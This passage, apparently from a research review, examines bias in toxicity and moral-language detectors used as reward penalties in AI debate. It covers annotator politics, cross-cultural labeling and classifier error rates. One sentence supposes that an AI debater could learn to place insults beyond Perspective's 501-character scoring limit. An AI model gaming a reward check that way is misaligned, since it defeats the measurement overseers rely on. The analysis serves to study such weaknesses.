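| Sap and colleagues: inoffensive tweets marked offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% | 0.075 |
| Sap and colleagues: average probability of "offensive", by inferred dialect | 38.7% | 18.5% | 0.040 |
| Sap and colleagues: average probability of "offensive", by stated race | 20.0% | 13.5% | 0.013 |
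| Davidson and colleagues: tweets marked offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 0.022 |
| Ghimire: average toxicity score | 0.279 | 0.148 | 0.026 |

Most of these losses are close to the 0.028 in the earlier example with invented numbers. The largest is almost six times the smallest, and the size depends on how the researchers chose the tweets and identified the groups. These losses would apply mainly to human debaters.

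### The rise and closure of Perspective

Perspective has been the standard tool for measuring toxicity since its launch in 2017. It was free, worked in 18 languages and handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that used or studied it. They conclude that it was never fit for its central role in research.

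Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but the instructions to annotators let them label a comment toxic if it met either condition. "The company knew that children were drinking lead" is not rude, but an annotator who thought it would drive people away could have marked it as toxic. A debater could then lose reward for stating an upsetting fact.

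The scores are also easy to misread. Jigsaw adjusted them to a set of comments in which half were toxic. Even if a score of 0.8 meant an 80% chance of toxicity in such a set, it would mean only about a 17% chance where 5% of comments are toxic. The tool also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, or roughly 80 words, which its documentation did not mention. An AI debater trained to lower its toxicity score could have learned to put insults after that point.

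Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time without numbering the versions. When researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number marked toxic fell by 49%. The ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark also changed. If this happened while AI debaters were in training, the penalty could fall by half even though nobody had changed λ.

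Perspective's errors differed by language. It scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 for toxicity and the same insult in English 0.97. If a debate used these scores to penalize toxicity, a Hindi speaker could use that insult against an opponent with almost no penalty.

*Toxic Bias* reports that Perspective scored German text as more toxic than text in other languages, across different translations, topics and sources. In one experiment, tweets scored 8.5% higher in German than in English translation, according to USC ISI's *Uncovering a German Toxic Language Bias in Google's AI Tool*. Translation may soften insults, which could explain part of that gap, but the researchers also found high scores for German summaries of Wikipedia articles, which contain few insults.

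Although the difference in average scores was small, Perspective would have flagged about four times as many tweets in German as in English. Few texts score above a high cutoff, so a small upward shift in scores can multiply the number flagged. A penalty based on the raw score would be much less sensitive to such a shift. If a speech scored 0.30 in English and 0.33 in German, the German debater would lose only 0.006 more reward at λ = 0.2.

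Jigsaw did not document who the annotators were or how they worked, so nobody outside it can tell where these differences came from. Hartmann and colleagues also note that Google and other companies disproportionately removed AAE when they used Perspective or similar tools to filter toxic text out of language models' training data. This may be one reason why AI models seldom write AAE. Researchers then used Perspective to grade some of the resulting models, but those grades could not show what Perspective's own errors had removed.

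Perspective will close on December 31, 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says more capable AI has reduced demand for a separate tool of this kind, and offers users no direct help in moving to another one. After the closure, nobody will be able to repeat a study that relied on Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets so that researchers can compare new tools with it.

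The alternatives have some of the same faults. Detoxify was trained on data that Jigsaw released and covers seven languages. Its makers say it scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. OpenAI's free moderation service has thirteen fixed categories, and OpenAI can change the model behind it without changing its name, as Jigsaw did.

Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are language models that anyone can download and that classify text using a definition the user writes. Hartmann and colleagues object that this leaves the definition to whoever writes the prompt, and that few people track changes to their prompts. When the scores are used as a training penalty, this is easier to fix than the other faults, because a designer could keep the same copy of the model and the same prompt throughout training. The scores would still need an audit for each group and language.

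### Audits of political bias

Few audits compare political sides directly. *Reasoning about Political Bias in Content Moderation*, by Jiang, Robertson and Wilson, applies two formal tests of bias to the removal of YouTube comments. Independence requires that removal be unrelated to a video's political leaning, which is much like requiring equal flag rates. Separation requires this only among comments that are alike in some justifiable respect, such as whether they contain hate speech, which is closer to requiring equal error rates.

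YouTube comments disappeared more often under right-leaning videos, but the researchers found no evidence of political bias after adjusting for hate speech and similar factors. This suggests that the gap came from differences in what commenters wrote. However, the researchers recorded the leaning of the video, not of the commenter, and YouTube uses both people and software to moderate. The adjustment would also hide any political skew in the measure of hate speech.

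Kim, Ortiz and colleagues (2020) examined party and dialect together in *Intersectional Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Datasets*, using the larger of the two collections that Sap and colleagues had studied. Annotators were up to 3.7 times as likely to label tweets abusive if they had AAE features. The pattern remained after adjustment for party, so party probably doesn't explain the whole dialect gap. But each writer's party was predicted from the text by a model with only 73% accuracy, so the adjustment may have removed only part of party's influence.

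Perspective performed poorly on tweets by members of Congress, the text that most resembles a policy debate. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study that compared its scores with human labels of incivility in these tweets. At the best cutoff, its F1 score was 0.33. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of uncivil tweets that are flagged, so a detector that flagged a third of the uncivil tweets and was right in a third of its flags would score 0.33.

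With that many mistakes, how evenly a penalty fell on the parties would depend heavily on whose tweets the tool wrongly flagged, and a single F1 score for all members of Congress cannot show this. None of these audits applied Dixon and colleagues' template test to political terms. Inserting "gun control" and "gun rights", or "pro-life" and "pro-choice", into otherwise identical sentences would show directly whether a detector scores one side's vocabulary higher.

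## Experiments on annotators: whose judgment a detector learns

A trained classifier learns what counts as outrage or toxicity from the people who labeled its examples. Other people might have labeled the same texts differently and so produced a different detector. Researchers have tested how much this matters by having the same posts labeled by people who differ in their politics, their country, or what they know about the writer.

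### How a majority vote hides disagreement

Suppose a designer building an outrage detector needs labels for passages from a debate about athletes who kneel during the national anthem. Two pools of annotators, A and B, read the same passages. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Passage | Marked as outrage by pool A | Marked as outrage by pool B | Average if 70% of annotators come from A | Average if 70% come from B |
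|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Kneeling betrays the soldiers who died for that flag." | 80% | 30% | 65% | 45% |
| "Punishing players who protest against racism is a disgrace." | 30% | 80% | 45% | 65% |

If most annotators come from pool A, a majority vote labels the first passage as outrage and the second as acceptable. If most come from pool B, the labels switch, even though each annotator's judgments stay the same.

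A classifier that learned pool A's majority labels perfectly would flag every passage like the first and none like the second. At λ = 0.2, a debater who always argued in the first style would lose 0.20 reward per debate, and the opponent would lose nothing. If the classifier instead learned to predict the average label, they would lose 0.13 and 0.09, a gap of 0.04. With equal numbers of annotators from each pool, both averages would be 55% and the gap would disappear.

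The usual accuracy test would not reveal the problem, because the test labels normally come from the same annotators as the training labels. Quality checks can make it worse. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on labeling, points out that a project can raise its agreement score by dropping annotators who differ from the rest, such as pool B in the example. Sirotkina (2026), in *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, argues that on political questions a single label favors whichever group has the most annotators. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that the safety rules learned from majority votes were closest to those of women, white people, college graduates and Generation Z, each the largest group in its category.

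Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, tested how classifiers handle posts that annotators disagree about. They used HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 posts, each labeled by three crowd workers as hate speech, offensive or normal. The workers disagreed on almost half of the training posts. A classifier trained on the majority labels matched them on 80% of undisputed test posts but only 58% of disputed ones. When it was wrong about posts on the border between "hate speech" and "offensive", its average confidence was still 0.71. A penalty based on such a confidence score would treat many debatable passages as fairly clear cases.

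Careless reading probably doesn't explain most of these disputes. The annotators also highlighted the words that led them to their labels. In 58% of the pairs who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive, at least half of the words highlighted by either person were highlighted by both. These pairs noticed many of the same words but drew the line between hateful and offensive in different places. HateXplain has no information about the annotators' backgrounds, so it cannot show whether political or cultural groups draw that line differently.

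### Political attitudes and toxicity ratings

In the first study in *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), 641 Americans rated how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English (AAE), and five contained swear words that did not refer to any group. The researchers chose posts that belonged to only one of these types, to separate reactions to swearing from reactions to dialect. Of the participants, 59% were liberal and 29% conservative; 85% were white and 13% Black.

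The table gives the correlation between conservatism and each rating. A positive number means that more conservative annotators gave higher ratings.

| Posts | Rated as offensive | Rated as racist |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Black | −0.374 | −0.441 |
| AAE | Not significant | 0.076 (just short of significance) |
| Swearing | 0.171 | Not significant |

More conservative annotators were therefore more lenient toward anti-Black posts and stricter about swearing. The first effect is much larger. The squared correlation, which gives the share of variation in ratings accounted for, is about 14% for the offensiveness of anti-Black posts, 3% for swearing, and well under 1% for AAE.

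Specific beliefs often predicted the ratings better than general politics did. Participants who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, which combined questions about denying racial inequality and resenting minorities, rated the anti-Black posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.574). People who thought hate speech does serious harm rated the same posts as more racist (0.528), and people who valued traditional norms rated swearing as more offensive (0.252). Recruiting equal numbers of liberals and conservatives would not necessarily balance these beliefs.

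The second study was closer to how companies and researchers usually collect labels. It had 173 annotators and 571 posts, and six people rated each post: two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators. This time, the posts could contain swearing or slurs as well as AAE or anti-Black content. Conservatives rated the AAE posts as more offensive and more racist, a clearer result than in the first study. The link was strongest for posts containing a slur that many Black Americans have reclaimed. For anti-Black posts, political leaning no longer had a significant effect, but people who scored higher on the racist beliefs scale still gave lower ratings.

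The skew changes direction with the content, so neither a conservative nor a liberal pool of annotators is simply strict or lenient. Some earlier hate speech datasets used annotators chosen for their liberal views. Sap and colleagues' results suggest that a detector trained on such labels would give higher toxicity scores to racial prejudice and lower scores to swearing than one trained on conservatives' labels.

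AI debaters need to make contested claims about race, though they rarely need to swear. In one of the study's anti-Black posts, the writer complains of not getting government benefits just for being white. A debater arguing against racial preferences might make much the same point more politely. If annotators' views on racial preferences affect how they label that argument, the detector will learn those views too.

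In *Hashtags as signals of political identity*, Powell, Kim and Smaldino (2023) found an even clearer reversal. They asked 1,244 Americans to rate tweets that ended in #BlackLivesMatter or #AllLivesMatter. People on the left were more likely to call the #AllLivesMatter tweets racist and offensive, and people on the right were more likely to say this of the #BlackLivesMatter tweets. Politics predicted the ratings better than age, gender, race or religiosity did.

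The political differences were generally smaller among participants who saw the same tweets without the hashtags. When the researchers added the hashtags to neutral tweets about subjects such as food, traffic and the weather, opponents of each movement became much more likely to call the tweets racist and offensive. They were reacting to the side the writer seemed to be on, since nothing else in the text was objectionable. If a detector learned from labels like these, a debater could lose reward for a slogan that merely identified its side.

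The participants were mostly liberal, so a majority vote would have marked more #AllLivesMatter tweets as offensive. But conservative annotators do not always flag less content. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of posts about US elections, Republicans and conservatives applied the label "hate speech" more often than others. The differences were small and depended on the label. For example, conservatives marked fewer posts as speculation.

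Sap and colleagues also compared Perspective's toxicity scores with the ratings from their second study. For anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of people who scored low. For AAE posts, the scores were closer to the racism ratings of women than of men, and closer to those of people with traditional values or strict views about correct English. They were also slightly closer to white annotators' ratings than to Black annotators'.

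The researchers describe this comparison as a pilot, and the differences by annotators' racist beliefs and by race fell just short of statistical significance. A correlation of 0.29 is weak, so Perspective's scores did not closely match either group's view of anti-Black posts.

### Telling annotators about the writer's dialect

Annotators' judgments also depend on what they know about the writer. Sap and colleagues tested this in their 2019 study of racial bias in classifiers, using 1,351 tweets from the two collections on which the classifiers were trained. They collected five new ratings per tweet in each of three conditions. One group of workers saw only the tweet. A second group also saw the tweet's likely dialect and was told that dialect could indicate the writer's race. A third group was instructed to consider the writer's likely race.

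Workers answered "no", "maybe" or "yes" to two questions, which the researchers scored as 0, 0.5 and 1. The results for AAE tweets were:

| What workers saw | Average: offensive to anyone | Answered "yes": offensive to anyone | Average: offensive to the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 0.55 | 42.5% | 0.33 |
| Dialect pointed out | 0.44 | 33.1% | 0.30 (not a significant change) |
| Race pointed out | 0.44 | 30.1% | 0.25 |

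If a detector reproduced the first column, pointing out dialect or race to annotators during labeling would reduce the reward an AAE speaker loses by 0.022 per debate at λ = 0.2. That is close to the 0.028 handicap in the earlier example of styles A and B.

The lower ratings could mean that the workers had corrected a mistake. Someone who doesn't know AAE may take "I saw his ass yesterday" as an insult, and learning that the tweet is in AAE gives them a reason to reconsider. But the workers may also have been trying not to seem prejudiced. About 75% of them were white, and Sap and colleagues acknowledge that this concern may change people's answers. Both sets of instructions mentioned race, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

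The two explanations make different predictions. If workers were correcting misreadings, their ratings should fall for harmless AAE tweets but stay high for real insults in AAE. If they were being cautious, ratings should fall for both. The published averages combine all the AAE tweets, so they can't show which explanation is right. Researchers could test this further by explaining to workers what the phrase means without mentioning race.

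Another check is whether the new ratings are closer to those of people who know the dialect, and the evidence on that is mixed. In the first study of *Annotators with Attitudes*, Black and white participants did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the posts in African American English (AAE), which counts against the idea that white annotators alone misread them. But the study used only five such posts, and not all Black Americans speak AAE. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026), however, found that annotators' ethnicity helped explain polarized toxicity and hate speech labels in all but one of the datasets it tested.

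*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) compared insiders and outsiders on a larger scale, using 6,822 machine-generated posts about eight groups, including Black people, Muslims, women and Asians. For each post, three members of the group it was about and three outsiders rated how toxic it would be to that group. The two sides disagreed on 27.5% of the posts, and outsiders were more often the ones who called a post toxic. This was especially common for posts about women, Jewish people and LGBTQ people, and also happened with posts about Black people. But with posts about Asians, outsiders more often missed harm that Asian annotators saw.

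These results concern posts about a group, not posts written in its dialect, so they support the misreading explanation only indirectly. They suggest that well-meaning outsiders can be too strict on a group's behalf. Replacing outsiders with insiders would not produce a single correct answer, because insiders also disagree with one another. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) argues that comparing insiders with outsiders misses such disagreements about reclaimed slurs.

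### Annotators in different countries

Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries in eight regions, all of whom said they read and wrote English well. Each person rated how offensive English comments from Jigsaw's toxicity datasets were, on a five-point scale from 0 to 4, then answered Atari and colleagues' moral questionnaire, the MFQ-2. Average ratings were highest in the Arab countries (1.19) and Latin America (1.13), and lowest in Oceania and the group of East and Southeast Asian countries that includes China (both 0.80). Giving half the participants a definition of extremely offensive language reduced the regional differences but did not remove them.

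The choice of country matters when annotators from different countries disagree about which comments are offensive. A pool of annotators that is stricter about everything does not favor either debater. One comment in the data asked whether majority support for things like adultery, abortion and same-sex marriage changes God's law. Most annotators in North America, Latin America, India and the Arab countries called it offensive, while most in Western Europe, Oceania, sub-Saharan Africa and East Asia did not. A debater making a religious argument about marriage could be penalized under the first set of labels but not the second.

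People's moral values partly explained the regional differences. Those who cared more about protecting others from harm, or about purity, tended to give higher ratings. This link came mainly from differences between people in the same country. People who scored one point above their country's average on care gave ratings 0.14 points higher on average, while the country's average score had no significant effect.

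Ratings also varied far more between individuals, who accounted for 39.5% of the variation, than between countries (2.9%) or regions (0.7%). Averaging ratings divides the individual share by the number of annotators. With three annotators per comment, it falls to about 13%, still well above the 3.6% for country and region combined. The two would be equal at about 11 annotators. In a typical dataset, a comment's label may therefore depend more on which few people rated it than on where they live. But adding annotators from the same country would average out only the individual differences, not the national ones.

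Davani and colleagues also found that Perspective's scores were closest to the majority labels of Latin America and the Arab countries and furthest from those of Oceania and East Asia. The scores were also slightly closer to the judgments of people who scored high on care. Many crowd workers live in the Global South, which may explain part of the regional pattern.

Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024), in *D3CODE*, used the same ratings to see which kinds of comment the regions disagreed about most. They measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the regions' majority labels. It was highest for comments that mentioned a social group (0.47), lower for a general sample (0.41), and lowest for comments that an automatic tool had identified as moral (0.31). The general sample consisted of comments that earlier annotators had disagreed about, so the fairest comparison is between the moral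 comments and those that mentioned a social group.

That is mildly encouraging for a moral-language penalty, but the participants were judging offensiveness. They might agree that "The company had a duty to protect families" is inoffensive and still disagree about whether it moralizes. The Hebrew and English labelers in Yeste and Rosso's data differed greatly on a question closer to whether a sentence moralizes.

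Countries that share a language can also disagree about what is hateful. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, had people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States label 1,580 English posts as hateful or not. Five people from each country rated each post, and the majority decided that country's label. All five countries agreed on only 56.2% of the posts. Australia and Britain agreed most often (83.7%), and Singapore and South Africa least (74.0%).

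The 56.2% figure overstates the national differences, because any small groups of annotators will disagree on some posts. When Lee and colleagues formed groups of five at random from all the countries, pairs of groups agreed on 81% of the posts on average, compared with 78.8% for pairs of countries. The average effect of nationality was therefore modest, although Singapore and South Africa were clearly further apart than chance would explain. Some of the gap may also come from recruitment, because the Singaporean annotators came from one crowd work platform, the Americans from another and the rest from a third.

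Language models can be skewed toward one country's judgments even without training on newly collected labels. GPT-4, released in 2023, matched the American labels on 80.6% of the posts and the Singaporean labels on 74.7%. Asking it whether a post was hateful in Singapore did not bring its answers closer to the Singaporean labels.

### What observers read into a post

Even a balanced pool of annotators can make the same mistake. Annotators who label outrage are usually guessing at someone else's feelings, and in the 2023 study by Brady and colleagues, observers saw more outrage in tweets than the writers reported feeling soon after posting. Observers who spent more time learning about politics on social media overestimated outrage more, so frequent users of political Twitter may be poor judges of how angry other users are. In further experiments, overestimating individuals' outrage also led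 people to overestimate the outrage of whole groups.

Observers can miss emotions as well as overestimate them. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 123 Americans labeled the emotions in 729 of their own social media posts, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". Six other people then labeled each post. On average, annotators who shared the writer's age group, gender and race found 29% of the emotions the writer had reported, and 38% of the emotions they named were correct. Annotators from other groups found 24%, and 36% of the emotions they named were correct. Both sets of annotators missed emotions more often than they named ones the writer had not reported.

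The two results are compatible because Brady and colleagues measured the intensity of one emotion, while Li and colleagues measured whether observers could pick the right emotions from a long list. An observer could overestimate the anger in a furious political tweet and still miss mild annoyance in a post about a late train.

Adding more observers may not correct such errors, because observers who agree may be making the same wrong guess. Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026), in *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, compared writers' and readers' labels for 1,440 posts that combined text and images. They measured agreement with F1, where 1 is a perfect match. For anger, readers matched each other at 0.52 but matched the writer at 0.44. A majority vote of three readers raised the match with the writer only to 0.47. Scores for disgust, the other main emotion in moral outrage, were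 lower but followed the same pattern.

Observers' labels may be better than writers' labels for a debate penalty, provided the observers resemble the judge. The penalty is meant to protect the judge, who is also an observer, and a calm sentence that most readers find furious may influence the judge as a furious one would. An AI debater's report of its own outrage would also be a doubtful standard. However, a detector trained on the reactions of heavy users of political Twitter would be a poor guide to how a calmer judge reads a debate.

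Overestimation would also favor one debater only if it were uneven. If observers' labels added 15 percentage points to one side's flag rate and 5 to the other's, the first side would end up 0.02 worse off than the second at λ = 0.2. In Powell and colleagues' hashtag experiment, people took offense at harmless tweets once they saw an opposing slogan, which is a reason to expect uneven errors. A designer could check for this by showing annotators the same argument with and without signs of which side it supports, then comparing their labels.

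## Tests of moral-language and outrage detectors, from word lists to language models

Someone designing a penalty for moral language would probably start with an existing detector. Researchers have tested several against human labels, and some of the tests show which kinds of moral argument a detector tends to miss. Direct comparisons of errors on liberal and conservative text are much harder to find.

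### Different tools, different findings

Researchers mostly use three word lists to measure moral language: the original moral foundations dictionary, a longer second version, and Hopp and colleagues' weighted dictionary. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found little overlap between them. The original and the second version share only 281 words, less than half of the original and 14% of the second. Almost 90% of the words in the weighted dictionary appear in neither of the others.

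Some entries also reflect the assumptions of the people who wrote the lists. The second version counts "father" as a word of authority and "mother" as a word of care. In a debate about child custody, penalizing all moral words would treat the two alike, but penalizing only care words would put the mother's advocate at a disadvantage. A single match can also decide a text's label. One 140-word post counted as about authority because it contained "refuse".

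Nguyen and colleagues built a replacement called Mformer. They trained five classifiers, one for each moral foundation, on 87,135 labeled tweets, news sentences and Reddit comments. They compared tools by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random text expressing the moral foundation higher than a random text that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Mformer scored between 0.83 and 0.85 on the five foundations, and a simpler classifier scored between 0.76 and 0.81. Word lists did worse than both. The method that compares a text with seed words scored only 0.51 to 0.59.

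That last result is surprising because Wang and Inbar's scores from a similar method agreed well with human judgments. Nguyen and colleagues used their own seed words and scored short, separate texts, so the method may work much less well under those conditions. A designer would need to test the chosen seed words on debate speeches before relying on either result.

Mformer also did best on 320 arguments from online debate platforms, with AUCs of 0.81 to 0.86. This is encouraging for AI debate, but the test did not separate arguments by political side. The labels are also unusually broad, because a tweet or comment counted as containing a foundation if even one annotator thought so. Mformer therefore learned the standard of the most sensitive annotator, and a penalty based on that standard would fall on passages that most people consider neutral.

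The choice of tool can change a study's conclusions. Nguyen and colleagues used Mformer to repeat an earlier analysis of Reddit posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly. In posts about family and marriage, every foundation except fairness had appeared prominent with the second word list, but only loyalty did with Mformer.

They also repeated a study of tweets for and against six political topics. With the original word list, the earlier researchers had found no link between moral language and people's views of Donald Trump. With Mformer, the team found links for authority, care and loyalty. The list probably missed much of the moral content, as word lists often do in short texts. But part of the change may come from the cutoff, since the team marked the highest-scoring 20% of tweets as containing each foundation, whatever the true share was.

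The same analysis shows why a foundation's usual political association is a poor guide to which side a penalty would hurt more. The odds that a tweet appealed to fairness were about twice as high among supporters of legal abortion as among opponents. But the odds of an appeal to care were 1.9 times as high among opponents, and those of an appeal to purity 3.4 times. In a debate on abortion, a penalty on care would therefore hurt the conservative side more, although questionnaires associate care with liberals. On climate change, skeptics often complained of unfair treatment, and the odds of an appeal to fairness were about ten times as high among them as among their opponents.

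### The Digital Outrage Classifier

The outrage detector that Brady and colleagues trained, called the Digital Outrage Classifier, is closer to what a designer would want if the aim were to stop debaters from browbeating the judge. Its training tweets came from five episodes:

| Episode | Politics of the users | Tweets | Share with outrage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the Supreme Court after an accusation of sexual assault | Mixed | 16,000 | 52% |
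| Video of students in Trump hats who appeared to harass a Native American man | Mixed | 2,500 | 26% |
| Forcible removal of a passenger from a United Airlines plane | Mixed | 2,500 | 20% |
| Police allegation that the actor Jussie Smollett had staged a hate crime against himself | Conservative | 2,500 | 23% |
| Supreme Court decision upholding a ban on transgender people in the military | Liberal | 2,500 | 53% |

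The classifier agreed with the human labels on 75% of tweets, and its F1 score was 0.71. About 44% of the tweets contained outrage, so a program that never flagged anything would have been right 56% of the time. In another test, Brady and colleagues measured how consistently eight experts labeled 500 tweets, then replaced one expert with the classifier. Reliability fell from 0.88 to 0.87. This small drop is only limited evidence of the classifier's accuracy, because the other seven experts still supplied most of the combined rating.

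The published check for political balance covers the annotators of the Kavanaugh tweets. Groups of five with mixed politics had a reliability of 0.69, and groups with the same politics averaged 0.70. If liberals and conservatives had each seen outrage mainly in the other side's tweets, the mixed groups should have agreed noticeably less. Training in a three-part definition of outrage may have helped the annotators avoid the partisan reactions that Powell and colleagues found in their hashtag experiment.

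Balanced labels don't guarantee a balanced classifier. The main article reports accuracy for all tweets together, not separately for liberal and conservative ones. Separate figures would be useful because more than half of the liberal users' training tweets about the military ban contained outrage, but less than a quarter of the conservative users' tweets about Smollett did. The network could therefore have learned to treat the vocabulary of transgender rights as a sign of outrage, much as early toxicity classifiers treated the word "gay" as a sign of toxicity. These two episodes supplied less than a fifth of the training tweets, so the effect could be small.

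Researchers already use such detectors in political comparisons. *Measuring exposure to misinformation from political elites on Twitter* found that users who followed less truthful politicians and organizations used more outraged language. The regression coefficient rose from 0.107 to 0.329 after adjustment for users' ideology. This can happen when the political side with more exposure to misinformation also has lower outrage scores. Users on that side may express less outrage, or the detector may miss more of it, and the regression cannot separate these two explanations.

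Brady and colleagues warn that their classifier may not work well outside political and moral discussion on Twitter, and that anyone using it on new text should test it first. A debate speech is usually longer than a tweet and answers an opponent point by point, so a designer would need to test the classifier on some hand-labeled speeches before using it in a penalty.

### Missed appeals to loyalty, authority and purity

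A general-purpose language model is easier to adapt to debate because the designer only has to write a definition. Skórski and Landowska (2025), in *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, tested five such models on about 35,000 tweets and 18,000 Reddit comments that people had labeled for the five moral foundations. For comparison, they trained a smaller model, DeBERTa, on part of the same data. The table shows, for each foundation, the share of tweets labeled with it that each model missed.

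| Model | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 34% | 34% | 82% | 61% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 30% | 29% | 71% | 55% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25% | 32% | 68% | 58% | 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 73% | 88% | 60% | 84% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 44% | 79% | 70% | 78% |
| DeBERTa, trained on labeled tweets | 24% | 23% | 27% | 17% | 26% |

Four of the five general-purpose models missed all three binding foundations more often than either care or fairness. The fifth, GPT-4o-mini, missed fairness more often than authority. The same was true for the Reddit comments.

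False positives added to the imbalance. Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly detected care in 34% of the tweets without it, but wrongly detected loyalty in only 8% of the tweets without loyalty.

On average, Claude Sonnet 4 caught about 71% of appeals to care and fairness and 37% of appeals to the other three foundations. These rates are close to the 80% and 40% assumed in the earlier example of two debaters who moralize equally often. With the measured rates and λ = 0.2, the debater who appeals only to care and fairness would lose 0.010 more reward than the one who appeals to all five foundations.

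Such a detector would favor whichever side argues more from loyalty, authority and purity. Among ordinary Americans on Twitter and primary candidates, conservatives usually do so more, but this pattern did not hold in congressional tweets or presidential debates.

The miss rates probably exaggerate the problem, because a text counted as containing a foundation if even one annotator thought so, as in Mformer's training data. If one annotator marked a foundation and the other two did not, a model that also left it unmarked would score a miss. If people disagree more about purity than about care, this rule alone would raise the miss rate for purity. DeBERTa had an advantage because it could learn from the training labels how broadly to mark each foundation.

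A penalty could also avoid much of the problem by using one score for moral language of any kind, since an appeal to loyalty would still count if the model mislabeled it as care. Scored this way, Claude Sonnet 4 missed only 15% of the tweets with moral content, but it also flagged 33% of the tweets without moral content, compared with 8% for DeBERTa. The published figures do not show whether the remaining misses were mostly appeals to the binding foundations.

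DeBERTa's more even results depend on training and testing it on the same kind of text. When Skórski and Landowska trained it on Reddit comments and tested it on tweets, it missed 46% of appeals to loyalty and 40% of appeals to authority, but only 26% to 29% of appeals to each of the other three foundations. These results are a better guide to how it would perform on debate speeches, which resemble neither tweets nor Reddit comments.

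Newer models have replaced all five general-purpose models. Better prompts also improved the five models' results somewhat, so a designer would have to repeat the test with a current model and the exact prompt planned for the penalty.

### How a detector distorts differences between groups

A detector can misstate how much two groups differ even if it makes mistakes on them at the same rates. Yeste and Rosso explain this with an example about human values. Suppose a value appears in 14% of the sentences in party manifestos and 6% of those in news articles. If a classifier finds half of the sentences that express the value and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it will flag 11.3% of manifesto sentences and 7.7% of news sentences. The average is nearly right, but the measured difference is 3.6 percentage points instead of 8.

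As the earlier formula for equal error rates implies, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by TPR − FPR, here 0.45. In the example of styles A and B, the detector likewise measured a usage gap of 14 points instead of 20. If a penalty is based on such a detector, the side that moralizes more therefore faces a gentler penalty than it would with a perfect detector.

Real classifiers follow the rule less closely. Yeste and Rosso tested a classifier that performed about as well as the best entries in a public competition on the same English texts. They tried several cutoffs and corrections and compared the results with expert labels for 19 values. In the second and third columns, 1 means the classifier's result matched the experts'. The last column covers differences between texts from nine languages.

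| Method | Total number of values found, relative to experts | Size of manifesto–news differences, relative to experts | Clear language differences detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard cutoff of 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 42% |
| Cutoff that gives the best F1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 52% |
| Cutoffs that match how often experts found each value | 1.01 | 0.96 | 49% |
| Average of calibrated scores | 1.00 | 0.66 | 58% |
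| Matched cutoffs, corrected with one set of error rates for all groups | 1.04 | 2.56 | 37% |
| Calibrated scores, corrected with labeled documents from each group | 1.00 | Not given | 86% |

Two of these cutoffs gave almost the same average F1, 0.335 and 0.336, but one found 28% too many values and the other was within about 1% of the right total. F1 doesn't count sentences correctly left unflagged, so flagging generously can raise the score for a rare value. The cutoff with the best F1 produced more than twice as many flags as the standard cutoff of 0.5. In a moral-language penalty, that would have roughly the same effect as doubling λ.

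Averaging calibrated scores is the closest match to a penalty based on a detector's raw score. This method got the total exactly right but shrank the differences between manifestos and news by about a third. Its scores were too low on average for whichever kind of text expressed a value more often, and too high for the other. If the same happened with moral language, the side that moralizes more would be penalized too little and the other side too much.

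Matched cutoffs seem to correct the shrinkage in differences between manifestos and news, but only because two errors cancel out. For example, the experts found one of the study's values, concern for equality and justice for everyone, more often in manifestos than in news, by 10.2 points. The classifier correctly found 55% of the manifesto sentences that expressed this value, compared with 41% of the news sentences. It also wrongly flagged 8.1% of the other manifesto sentences, compared with 2.8% of the other news sentences. Both gaps raise the count for manifestos relative to news, which happens to offset the usual shrinkage. In comparisons between languages, the two errors did not cancel, and the differences shrank by about 40%.

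This explains why a standard correction can make estimates worse. The correction subtracts the false positive rate from the flag rate, then divides the result by the difference between the true and false positive rates. In the invented example, that restores the true figures of 14% and 6%. But the real classifier's errors had already offset the shrinkage, so the correction enlarged differences that were about the right size, turning the 10.2-point difference into 30.4 points.

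A simpler remedy is to measure the shrinkage on labeled texts and divide the measured difference by it. In the invented example, dividing 3.6 by 0.45 recovers the 8 points. For comparisons between languages, this brought the differences to about 90% of their proper size on average. It also magnified random errors in small differences, and it failed when Yeste and Rosso used the shrinkage measured between languages to correct the comparison of manifestos with news. A designer who had measured the shrinkage between English and German debaters could not assume that it also held between liberals and conservatives.

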